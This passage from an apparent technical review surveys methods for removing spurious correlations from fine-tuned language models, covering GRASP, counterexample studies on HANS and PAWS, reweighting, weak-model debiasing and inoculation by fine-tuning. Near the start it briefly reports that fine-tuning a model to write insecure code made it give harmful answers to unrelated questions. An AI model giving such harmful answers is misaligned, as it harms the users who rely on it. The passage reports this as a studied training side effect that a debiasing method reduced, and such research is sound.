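The weak-model methods need either a description of the shortcut or a weak model that happens to learn it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that looks for the correlate in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. They first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, learning an update ΔW for each of many weight matrices. For each update, they find the single pattern uvᵀ that accounts for the largest part of it, where v is a direction in the layer's input and u is the direction in which the update then pushes its output. They discard the fine-tuned model, return to the pre-trained one and train again, this time replacing each gradient g with

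g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ.

This removes the part of g that lies along the pattern. The pre-trained model keeps whatever it already had there, but fine-tuning can add almost nothing to it. NFL instead limits all changes, including useful ones.

The method works if the strongest pattern is the correlate and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this holds approximately under three assumptions. The correlate must change the weights in the same direction on every example, the task must spread its changes over many directions, and the correlate must surprise the pre-trained model enough to produce large gradients. If m is the strength of the average task gradient, s that of the correlate and r the number of directions over which the task spreads, the main term in the error is at most

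2m/(s√r).

With s ten times m and r = 25, that is 0.04, where 0 means that the method finds the correlate exactly.

GRASP was also tested on models that generate text. Earlier researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, apparently because the training examples share a malicious character. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4% of a 32-billion-parameter model's coherent answers to general questions were harmful. GRASP reduced this to zero, and the model still wrote insecure code, its assigned task, 92% of the time, compared with 94% without GRASP. An earlier method, which requires labels for the unwanted behaviour, left 0.5% of answers harmful and lowered the rate of insecure code to 85%.

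GRASP was less effective in a smaller model trained on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. On political topics unrelated to finance, the estimated probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 34% to 47% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 40% with GRASP. Both methods lowered the score for substance of the model's financial advice, from 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

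Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that seemed to meet their assumptions, but the refund labels might not. The labels follow a one-word rule, so the strongest pattern could be the word "refund", angry tone or the complaint itself, and the method would block whichever it was. Angry tone may also be hard to find this way, because a pre-trained model was trained on many angry complaints and probably already associates the two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails for such natural correlations, and suggest that practitioners inspect the pattern and decide whether to remove it. The company would not need to label the tone of its messages, but someone would still have to decide whether the model should ignore it.

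## Counterexamples mixed into the training data

Few correlations in real text are perfect, so most training sets contain some counterexamples that nobody added on purpose. If a pre-trained model learns well from these, developers could correct a bias by collecting more of them or by giving the existing ones more weight in training.

### A few hundred among hundreds of thousands

MultiNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues counted 727 in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues had found only 261 examples that contradict the overlap shortcut, so the two groups evidently counted differently. In a dataset of 364,000 question pairs from the website Quora, only 247 pairs use the same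 words to ask different questions.

Tu and colleagues suspected that pre-trained models do better than others on HANS because they generalise well from these rare examples. To test this, they removed more and more of the non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI, starting with those with the highest word overlap, and fine-tuned several models on what remained. Removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference to accuracy on HANS, but removing the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. With 6.4% of the data removed this way, most of the pre-trained models were close to guessing, like networks that had never been pre-trained. RoBERTa-large did slightly better.

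The 6.4% comes to about 25,000 pairs, about 35 times as many as the 727 pairs that most resemble HANS. Many of the removed pairs must have had only partial overlap, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 727 alone contributed. A test on the Quora data, described below, is more precise.

In the prompting experiments of 2021, RoBERTa-large scored 63% on HANS before any fine-tuning, so it could judge some of its sentences without having seen a labelled counterexample. Tu and colleagues may therefore go too far when they conclude that pre-training does not enable models to extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. Perhaps the counterexamples in MultiNLI partly protect an ability that the rest of the data would suppress.

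### Model size and the difficulty of the pattern

The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on either MultiNLI or the Quora questions, averaged over five runs. PAWS is a test set of question pairs that use the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

| Model | Pre-training text | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
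|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-base, random weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Larger models and more pre-training text both helped on HANS but hardly helped on PAWS, where BERT-base scored lower than the same network without pre-training.

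Tu and colleagues looked for the reason by fine-tuning models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test. Every model soon reached 100% on new HANS examples, but the models struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with all the examples. HANS is generated from a few templates, and its sentences average 9 words, compared with 21 for PAWS. The few hundred counterexamples in the Quora data may therefore be too few for a pattern this hard. Lovering and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since models needed more counterexamples when the target feature was harder to extract.

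Accuracy also varied within HANS. BERT-base scored 76% on the lexical overlap pairs, 59% on the constituent pairs and 53% on the subsequence pairs. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI are lexical overlap pairs, so the model did best on the kind with the most counterexamples. A company that wants to correct several mistakes at once should probably not expect one kind of counterexample to correct them all.

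### Longer training and related tasks

Rare examples also take longer to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 passes over the training data, its accuracy on ordinary validation pairs stopped rising after about five passes. Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap kept rising for about ten, and the training loss on such pairs took more than 15 to approach zero. Bandel and colleagues later found the same delay for word overlap.

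Tu and colleagues also tried multi-task learning, in which one network trains on several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. Adding MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS to training on the Quora questions raised BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% and RoBERTa-base's from 42.6% to 51.7%, without lowering accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs. With MultiNLI as the main task, BERT-base's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, but RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large did not improve.

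HANS, one of the added datasets, is full of counterexamples to word overlap, but these don't explain the gain. Leaving out HANS lowered BERT-base's score on PAWS by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MultiNLI lowered it by 3.6. The researchers then removed small groups of examples to see which ones the gain depended on.

| Removed from the multi-task training data | BERT-base on PAWS |
|---|---:|
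| Nothing | 45.9% |
| 727 high-overlap counterexamples from MultiNLI | 44.3% |
| 727 random pairs from MultiNLI | 45.0% |
| 228 high-overlap counterexamples from Quora | 38.2% |
| 228 random pairs from Quora | 44.3% |

Those 228 pairs are 0.06% of the Quora data, yet without them the model lost nearly 8 of the roughly 10 points it had gained. The related tasks evidently helped it learn more from the counterexamples it already had. This is the strongest evidence that a tiny minority of examples can matter, although accuracy on PAWS remained poor even with the 228 pairs included.

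### Adding counterexamples on purpose

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of the original training set. A program generated the pairs from the same 30 kinds of template as HANS, without repeating any HANS example. In half of them, the first sentence entailed the second. BERT trained on the expanded set did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that ignores word order dropped from 72.4% to 66.0% on MultiNLI and still failed the HANS pairs that depend on order.

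BERT might have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues left some kinds of template out of the added data and tested it on those. It did well on sentences that open with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably", apparently because it had learned from other constructions that a clause in the premise need not be true. But it got every entailed passive wrong. The added data still had non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. If a company added angry messages that are not complaints but none that are, it could cause the same kind of mistake.

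BERT also improved on a dataset from other researchers, which compares sentences such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" with versions that swap the two animals. HANS, by contrast, has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. The improvement was dramatic on the short examples and modest on the long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that length made the difference, because most HANS sentences are short. BERT therefore learned something beyond the templates of the added examples, but the experiment did not establish how many examples it needed. The 15,000 new non-entailed pairs gave it far more evidence against the shortcuts than MultiNLI alone provides.

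### Giving existing examples more weight

Writing new examples is expensive, and a cheaper option is to make the existing ones count for more. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried this for thousands of words at once. They gave each training example i a weight qᵢ, chosen so that for every common word j and every label y, as nearly as possible,

Σ qᵢ · 1[word j in xᵢ and yᵢ = y] / Σ qᵢ · 1[word j in xᵢ] = 1/k,

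where k is the number of labels and 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. After a perfect reweighting, no single word would predict the label. In training, each example's loss is multiplied by its weight.

In SNLI, 2,368 training examples containing the word "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. If no other word mattered, balancing the three labels would require giving those 13 examples twice the combined weight of the 2,368 contradictions. Each of the 13 would then count about 364 times as much as a contradiction.

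Serrano and colleagues tested for bias using the words most strongly associated with each label in the original data. They took test examples containing such a word and compared a model's accuracy on those with the word's usual label to its accuracy on those with another label. They then calculated how probable the result would be if the model's errors were spread at random over the two groups. A very low probability is strong evidence that the model does better when the usual label is right.

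The table covers the three datasets that were successfully rebalanced. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Imbalance is the average difference between a label's share of the examples containing a given word, or pair of neighbouring words, and its share of all examples. Each p-value is the highest from three runs of RoBERTa-large, so it comes from the run with the weakest evidence of bias.

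| Dataset | Word imbalance, before and after | Word-pair imbalance, before and after | Highest p-value, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SNLI | 0.057, 0.040 | 0.059, 0.122 | 2.2 × 10⁻²³, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Quora | 0.154, 0.047 | 0.215, 0.224 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.042, 0.012 | 0.134, 0.173 | 0.053, 0.76 |

Reweighting made single words less informative in all three datasets, but the models trained on SNLI and Quora still showed clear evidence of bias. Networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased too, so pre-training was not the only cause. On MultiNLI, whose words were already fairly balanced, the method failed and raised the imbalance from 0.022 to 0.084.

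Serrano and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that extra weight adds no variety, so a model is still trained on only 13 uses of "nobody" outside a contradiction. This fits the 2026 experiments in which the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. Another possibility is that the model learns the bias through word pairs, which became more informative after reweighting. The researchers measured that increase in the training data, not in the models. Part of the increase may be a side effect of reweighting, since a few heavily weighted examples can upset the balance of any word pair they contain.

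Their conclusion, that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias, is reasonable for SNLI and Quora. It fits QNLI less well, because there the evidence of bias disappeared from RoBERTa-large, though not from a network trained from scratch on the same reweighted data. The p-values measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the difference in accuracy, so they don't show how much bias was left. Some of that difference may not come from bias. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely show what someone's favourite thing is, so hypotheses containing "favorite" are nearly always neutral. The exceptions may be odd or badly labelled, and even an unbiased model could be less accurate on them.

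### Larger generative models

Most of these experiments used models from 2018 and 2019. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. They built nine training sets for arithmetic, questions about a document, and writing under constraints. Each set had two versions, with an irrelevant pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one set, the pattern was that correct answers contained a date and rejected ones did not.

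The study compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the correct answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers marked individually as good or bad. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then 90%, averaged over the three models, for five of the nine training sets.

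| Task and pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic: correct answers contain certain words | 55.1%, 56.7% | 77.5%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 78.7%, 77.9% | 80.0%, 75.1% |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9%, 42.3% | 31.1%, 30.2% | 30.4%, 31.7% |
| Documents: answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% | 30.2%, 29.0% |
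| Documents: the correct answer is always "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.9%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 20.0% |

Accuracy changed by three points or less in 21 of the 27 comparisons across all nine sets and three methods. Six of those 21 are uninformative because the models almost always failed the task at both levels. The largest drop came when 90% of the training answers were "no answer". A model that learns to give that reply is following most of its training examples, so this is closer to training on the wrong task than to learning a shortcut.

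The small changes elsewhere are encouraging, but they don't show that 10% of counterexamples is enough, because the remaining examples lacked the pattern rather than contradicting it. A correct answer without a date shows that dates are unnecessary, but not that an answer with a date can be wrong. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the rejected answers, so it could teach a model to add dates but not that dates separate right answers from wrong ones. DPO and KTO use both right and wrong answers, but the date pattern barely affected models trained with those methods either.

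Accuracy can also hide a growing reliance on a correlate. Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, fine-tuned Llama 3 to recognise toxic comments, using data in which mentions of identity, such as a religion or ethnic group, correlate with toxicity. They varied the share of the majority group, the comments that fit this correlation. To measure how much the model relied on meaning, they took texts that it had classified correctly and made two edited versions of each, one with a different meaning and one with only different wording. Their measure is

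P(answer changes | meaning changed) − P(answer changes | only wording changed).

If a model changed its answer for 70% of the edits to meaning and 10% of the edits to wording, it would score 0.6. As the majority's share rose, accuracy on majority comments stayed high but this score fell, which suggests that the model was relying more on identity and less on the comment's content. On minority comments, accuracy and the score moved together. Accuracy on a test set of mostly majority comments would therefore not have shown the change. The refund company would have the same problem if nearly all its test messages were angry complaints and calm enquiries.

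### Finding counterexamples through a weak model's errors

Adding or upweighting counterexamples normally requires knowing the correlate. One way around this is to use the errors of a weak model, as in the debiasing methods that Mendelson and Belinkov studied. Two groups showed in 2020 that the weak model does not have to be built around a known shortcut.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a model that relies on shortcuts by fine-tuning BERT on only 2,000 MultiNLI examples for three passes. To check that a model learns shortcuts first, they took the full dataset and added a number that usually indicated the correct label to 30% of the hypotheses. Early in training, BERT was right about nearly every test example where the number was correct and wrong about nearly every one where it was misleading.

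The simplest way to use the weak model is to multiply the main model's loss on each example by 1 − p_b, where p_b is the weak model's probability for the example's label. This is the earlier weighting formula with γ = 1. This weighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% achieved with a weak model designed around word overlap. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Making the weights gradually more equal during training recovered about a point of that drop, and HANS accuracy rose to 69.7%.

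On the Quora questions, performance on ordinary examples dropped much more. The F1 score for PAWS pairs with different meanings rose from 17.6 to 69.9, but for ordinary pairs with the same meaning it fell from 87.9 to 75.7. Many ordinary examples are easy for the weak model, and giving them little weight discards much of the useful information in them.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, used a very small pre-trained model as the weak one, with 4 million parameters against BERT's 110 million, and trained it on the whole dataset. Instead of weighting examples, they added the two models' scores during training and adjusted only the main model. With two classes, let w and m be the log-odds that the weak and main models give to the example's label. The loss is then

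log(1 + exp(−(m + w))),

and the push on the main model's score has size 1 − σ(m + w), where σ turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose the weak model is confidently wrong, with w = −5. Even when the main model is already 99.3% sure of the label (m = 5), the push is still 0.5, compared with 0.007 in ordinary training. If the weak model is confidently right (w = 5), the main model receives a push of only 0.007 when it is undecided, instead of 0.5. At test time, the main model works alone.

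| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed HANS pairs | Non-entailed HANS pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small weak model | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, combined with the weak model | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, combined loss plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose by 30 points, but its average accuracy across the entailed and non-entailed groups rose by about 6, because it became worse at recognising entailment. Part of the change came from BERT being less biased towards answering "entailed", as with the balanced data in Delbari and Pilehvar's experiment.

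Sanh and colleagues also examined 1,000 training examples that their weak model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for a pair with high word overlap. Both are well-known shortcuts, and the model learned them without anyone specifying them in advance. The remaining 14% may include less familiar shortcuts, which a method aimed only at overlap would miss. Utama and colleagues found some benefit from targeting more than overlap. With one of their training methods, the general weak model improved BERT's accuracy on all four of the other NLI datasets they tried, by 0.4 to 3 points, while the one built around overlap lowered it slightly on two.

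### Counterexamples and label errors look alike

These methods treat a confident error by the weak model as a sign that the example contradicts a shortcut. But the weak model's prediction also differs from the label when an ordinary example is mislabelled. Chong and colleagues used the same signal, high loss, to search for labelling mistakes.

Suppose the refund company has labelled its 1,000 messages by hand, with random errors in 5% of the labels. Its weak model has learned to detect angry tone and assigns 90% probability to its answer. Tone points to the correct answer for 900 messages, and the other 100 are counterexamples. On average, weighting each message by 1 − p_b gives the following result.

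| Kind of message | Number | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, correct label | 855 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Ordinary, wrong label | 45 | 0.9 | 19% |
| Counterexample, correct label | 95 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Counterexample, wrong label | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

Weighting raises the correctly labelled counterexamples from 9.5% of the data to 40% of the weight, and the wrong labels from 5% to 19%. Both shares increase about fourfold because the weighting does not distinguish a calm complaint from a calm enquiry mislabelled "complaint". The weighting may still be worthwhile, because after it is applied, the share of labels that angry tone fits falls from 86% to 41%, while the share that the target concept fits falls only from 95% to 81%.

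The trade-off gets worse as counterexamples become rarer. If the shortcut were right for 99% of messages, with the same 5% of random errors, about 84% of the messages with a high weight would be mislabelled. A large model could memorise these wrong labels, and Sanh and colleagues' version would make this more likely, because it keeps pushing the main model towards a label long after ordinary training would have stopped.

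Methods for noisy labels can instead remove correctly labelled counterexamples. Co-teaching trains on examples with a low loss, assuming the others are probably mislabelled. If the company dropped the 140 messages whose labels disagree with tone, it would remove 45 wrong labels but also all 95 correctly labelled counterexamples, and tone would then predict every remaining label. It would be better to use the weak model to flag the 140 messages and have someone read them and correct the labels, which takes much less work than checking all 1,000.

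None of this works well for labels made by the "refund" rule. A weak model that learns the rule fits every label, so there are no errors to upweight. If it learns angry tone instead, its predictions conflict with 140 heuristic labels, 100 of which are wrong. With the same 90% confidence, weighting raises the share of wrong labels from 16% to 45%. This discourages the main model from relying on tone, which fits 41% of the weighted labels, but the target concept fits only 55%. The rule still fits all of them, as it would under any weights.

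## Further training on counterexamples after a bias has formed

Changing the mix or weighting of the training data means training a new model. A company whose model is already in use may prefer to keep it and train it a little longer on examples it gets wrong. Smit and colleagues improved their X-ray model with a second training stage like this, and Zhu and colleagues developed the idea into a general procedure. Whether such a correction works depends on what one measures.

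### Four measures of a correction

Suppose the refund company's model has learned to detect angry tone. The company trains it further on calm complaints, and it then recognises 40 of the 50 calm complaints in the table. However, it also becomes more likely to mistake other calm messages for complaints, and mislabels 61 of the 610 that are not complaints.

| Measure | Messages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
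|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average over all messages | 1,000 | 90% | 87.9% |
| Trained kind of counterexample (calm complaints) | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Other kind of counterexample (angry, not complaints) | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary messages, where tone gives the right answer | 900 | 100% | 93.2% |

If counterexamples are a share m of all messages, and accuracy rises by g points on them and falls by l points on the rest, average accuracy changes by

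m g − (1 − m) l.

When a tenth of the messages are counterexamples (m = 0.1), losing one point of accuracy on ordinary messages cancels a gain of nine points on counterexamples. Researchers often report accuracy on the original test set, which usually has few counterexamples. That figure reflects performance on ordinary examples fairly well, but it changes little when further training corrects the bias.

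### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) studied why models fail on challenge sets, which are test sets designed to expose a weakness. They took a model trained on ordinary data and continued training it on a small number of challenge examples, stopping once accuracy on the original validation data had not improved for five passes. They then tested it on new examples from both the original data and the challenge set, and distinguished three outcomes.

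| Challenge test | Original test | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original training data lacked such examples, and the model can learn from them |
| No change | No change | The model cannot adapt to this kind of example |
| Usually rises | Falls | The challenge data conflict with the original data, for instance in their label proportions or habits of wording |

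The experiments used older networks without BERT's kind of pre-training. Two of the challenge sets add a pointless phrase to NLI hypotheses. "And true is true" disturbs models that rely on word overlap, and "and false is not true" disturbs those that rely on negation. After further training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI, a network called ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on each set and stayed accurate on the original test. Further training made little difference on the sets with misspelled words or very long premises. A version of ESIM that reads individual letters did no better on the misspellings.

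The numerical reasoning set produced the third outcome. ESIM caught up completely after training on 100 examples but became substantially less accurate on ordinary pairs. It probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. In this set, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral, so a model can do well by learning a few such regularities. Three simple rules correctly label over 80% of the set.

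The quick success with the added phrases is open to a similar doubt, because the phrase never varies and a model could learn to ignore it while still relying on word overlap everywhere else. The second outcome doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because it may only need more examples. ESIM had little to gain on long premises, since it was only 2.5 points worse on them to begin with.

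Liu and colleagues also tested question answering, using passages that end with a misleading sentence. After training on 400 of these passages, a network called BiDAF regained more than 60% of the accuracy it had lost on them, but its performance on ordinary passages fell by 7%. Because the misleading sentence always comes last, BiDAF may simply have learned to ignore the last sentence.

In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) built a test for this by shuffling the sentences in each passage. They used ELECTRA-small, a pre-trained network. Before any correction, it correctly answered 45% of the questions whose passages contained a truly distracting sentence and 75% of the others. For a question about where Super Bowl 50 took place, adding the sentence "Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago" to the passage changed the model's answer to Chicago.

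They report that training on the examples where the model's answers had varied most from one pass to the next brought faster improvement than training on random examples, with little loss on other question sets. However, they drew up to 700 training examples from a challenge set of 1,787 and measured the improvement on the full set, so some of it may be memorisation. Shuffling also leaves the wording of the distractors unchanged, so a model could learn to avoid odd names such as "Champ Bowl".

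### A contrast set for ELECTRA-small

*From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (Petrov, 2025) applied the same idea to NLI. Petrov used a program to make a contrast set of 14,363 SNLI examples, each edited slightly so that its correct label changed. Further training on 20% of these examples raised ELECTRA-small's accuracy on the rest from 74.9% to 90.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.8% to 89.3%. Most of the improvement came within the first 1,500 examples.

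This looks like the first of the three outcomes, but it comes from a small, single-author study of one model with 14 million parameters. The same program generated the training and test examples, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that program. Some labels are also doubtful. For example, "Some people are hiking on a forest trail" is labeled as contradicting a description of friends hiking up a rocky mountain trail, though mountains can have forests.

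Petrov concludes that the model came to rely less on superficial patterns, because word overlap explained 35% of its errors before the correction and 10% afterwards. These percentages come from reading 20 errors before and 20 after, so they represent a drop from about seven errors to two. The later errors were more often ambiguous or unexplained. That is compatible with less reliance on overlap, but 20 errors are too few to show whether another shortcut had replaced it.

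### Gains on one kind of example and losses on another

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, directly tested whether a correction for one kind of edit carries over to others. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to judge statements about a table of facts, then trained separate copies further, each on 500 examples of one kind of edit. Typing errors and paraphrases normally leave the right answer unchanged, while a negation or a different number or place can reverse it. The table below gives accuracy in per cent.

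| Further training on | Original test | Typing errors | Negation | Numbers | Places | Paraphrases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 72.7 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Typing errors | 75.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 |
| Places | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 |
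| Paraphrases | 73.6 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 |

Training on negation raised accuracy on negation by 25 points but lowered it by nearly 6 points on the original test. Training on numbers greatly improved accuracy on places, and vice versa, but both reduced accuracy on almost everything else. Training on places raised average accuracy over the five kinds of edit from 61.7% to 65.1%, even though accuracy fell by 10 points on typing errors and 14 points on paraphrases.

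The transfer between numbers and places may come from the model answering "contradiction" more often rather than reading the tables better. In the paper's examples of both, the edit turns a true statement into a contradiction. If most of the edits do this, a model could gain on both sets just by giving that answer more often, which would also explain its losses on the original test. Liu and colleagues warn that their method is uninformative when one label dominates the challenge set, because a model can then improve by favoring that label.

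*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off on the same dataset. Further training on edited statements improved accuracy on edited statements whose label had changed, and training on counterfactual examples improved accuracy on counterfactual examples, but both lowered accuracy on the original tests. Gupta and colleagues also mixed all five kinds of edit in one final training stage, because a model trained on one kind after another often forgets the earlier ones.

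### Clean labels after biased ones

The corrective examples can be ordinary data with better labels, rather than examples chosen to target a known mistake. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) used online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments and replaced those for another 878,620 with the average prediction of nine BERT classifiers, each stopped early in training. Such classifiers tend to exaggerate the link between toxicity and mentions of groups defined by religion, race, sexuality or gender.

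They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random non-toxic one.

| Training of BERT | AUC against human labels |
|---|---:|
| Human labels only | 94.2–94.3% |
| Both sets mixed | 94.2–94.3% |
| Both sets mixed, with a separate output layer for each | 94.7% |
| Both sets mixed, then human labels only | 94.9% |

Training on a mix of human labels and nearly 900,000 biased labels worked no better than training on the human labels alone. The biased labels helped when training ended with a stage on the human labels. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the last stage also added as many as 20 passes over the human labels. Giving each set of labels its own output layer, without a last stage, produced about two thirds of the improvement. Treating the two sources differently during training seems to matter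 most, and putting the better labels last is one way to do that.

The effect on bias depends on the measure. Let s be the toxicity score that the model gives to a comment.

| Measure | Definition | Least biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(s of a toxic comment > s of a non-toxic one), both mentioning the group | Human labels last |
| BPSN AUC | P(s of a toxic comment not mentioning the group > s of a non-toxic one mentioning it) | Human labels last |
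| Negative AEG | P(s of a non-toxic comment mentioning the group > s of a non-toxic one not mentioning it) − ½ | Human labels only |

Adding the same amount to the score of every comment about Muslims would leave the subgroup AUC unchanged, because the order of those comments would stay the same. It would raise the negative AEG, because harmless comments about Muslims would score higher relative to other harmless comments. BPSN AUC, which compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, reflects both kinds of error. If the correlate is a mention of the group, both comments in each comparison are counterexamples.

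All the models did badly on the third measure. They gave the harmless comment about a group the higher score 67.7% to 68.2% of the time, whereas an unbiased model would do so half the time. The last stage barely changed this. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this stage improved results on the first two measures by making the model more accurate generally, rather than less biased. The human labels have some of the same bias, so they may have contained little evidence against it.

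When the accuracy of the biased labels rose from 95% to 95.5%, the advantage of finishing on human labels over simple mixing shrank from 0.6 points to 0.1.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a biased model still encodes the information it needs to classify texts correctly, changing how its output layer uses that information may be enough to correct the bias. Last-layer retraining keeps the network's representation Φ(x) of each text fixed and learns only new weights θ_y for the score Φ(x) · θ_y of each class y. This takes little compute, and Chew and colleagues recovered much of their model's lost accuracy this way, although they used unbiased reviews with reliable labels.

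Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels used for retraining. One dataset contains the same kind of online comments, divided into four groups by whether they are toxic and whether they mention a minority. Another contains photographs of land and sea birds, usually against a matching background. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the group where the model does worst.

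| Method | Comments: 0%, 10%, 30% flipped | Birds: 0%, 10%, 30% flipped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal numbers from each group | 80, 80, 81 | 92, 90, 78 |
| RAD | 81, 79, 54 | 91, 79, 20 |
| SELF | 61, 60, 60 | 93, 8, 1 |
| RAD after a vote among neighbours | 81, 81, 79 | 91, 91, 87 |

The first method requires someone to record which group each training example belongs to. RAD and SELF avoid this by looking for examples that a biased classifier gets wrong, which are probably counterexamples. RAD gives these errors extra weight, and SELF retrains only on those with the highest loss. Both therefore also collect wrongly labeled examples, as do the methods that rely on a weak model's errors. SELF selects them more strongly, which is how 10% noise could push accuracy on the worst group of birds far below chance. SELF did poorly on the comments even without noise, probably because it takes equal numbers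 from both classes even though few comments are toxic.

The repair in the last row replaces each label with the majority label among the examples whose Φ(x) is most similar. It works well for random errors, but the examples most similar to a mislabelled refund enquiry may be mostly other mislabelled refund enquiries, in which case the vote would keep the wrong label. In a model that represents messages mainly by tone, the vote could even remove good evidence by changing the correct label of a calm complaint, because most of the similar examples would be calm non-complaints. Stromberg and colleagues assumed a network trained on correct labels, whose representations separate the classes well.

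### Evidence from image models

Results from image networks are more encouraging, although they may not carry over to language. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pre-trained one network to tell men from women and others on more neutral tasks, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to recognise 11 attributes. The network pre-trained on gender was more biased than the others on only four of the 11. The bias persisted most when the attribute was hard to see and strongly correlated with gender. For earrings, about 512 photographs were enough to remove the difference between the networks, while bags under the eyes took about 4,096.

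They then changed the fine-tuning data for a standard pre-trained network. In the original data, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the network wrongly predicted bags far more often for men. The gap below is the difference between men's and women's rates of that error, in percentage points. The test data kept the original 20% share of women.

| Women among training images with bags | New images: AUC, gap | Reweighted images: AUC, gap |
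|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.88, 46 | 0.89, 45 |
| 30% | 0.88, 27 | 0.89, 34 |
| 40% | 0.85, 5 | 0.86, 17 |

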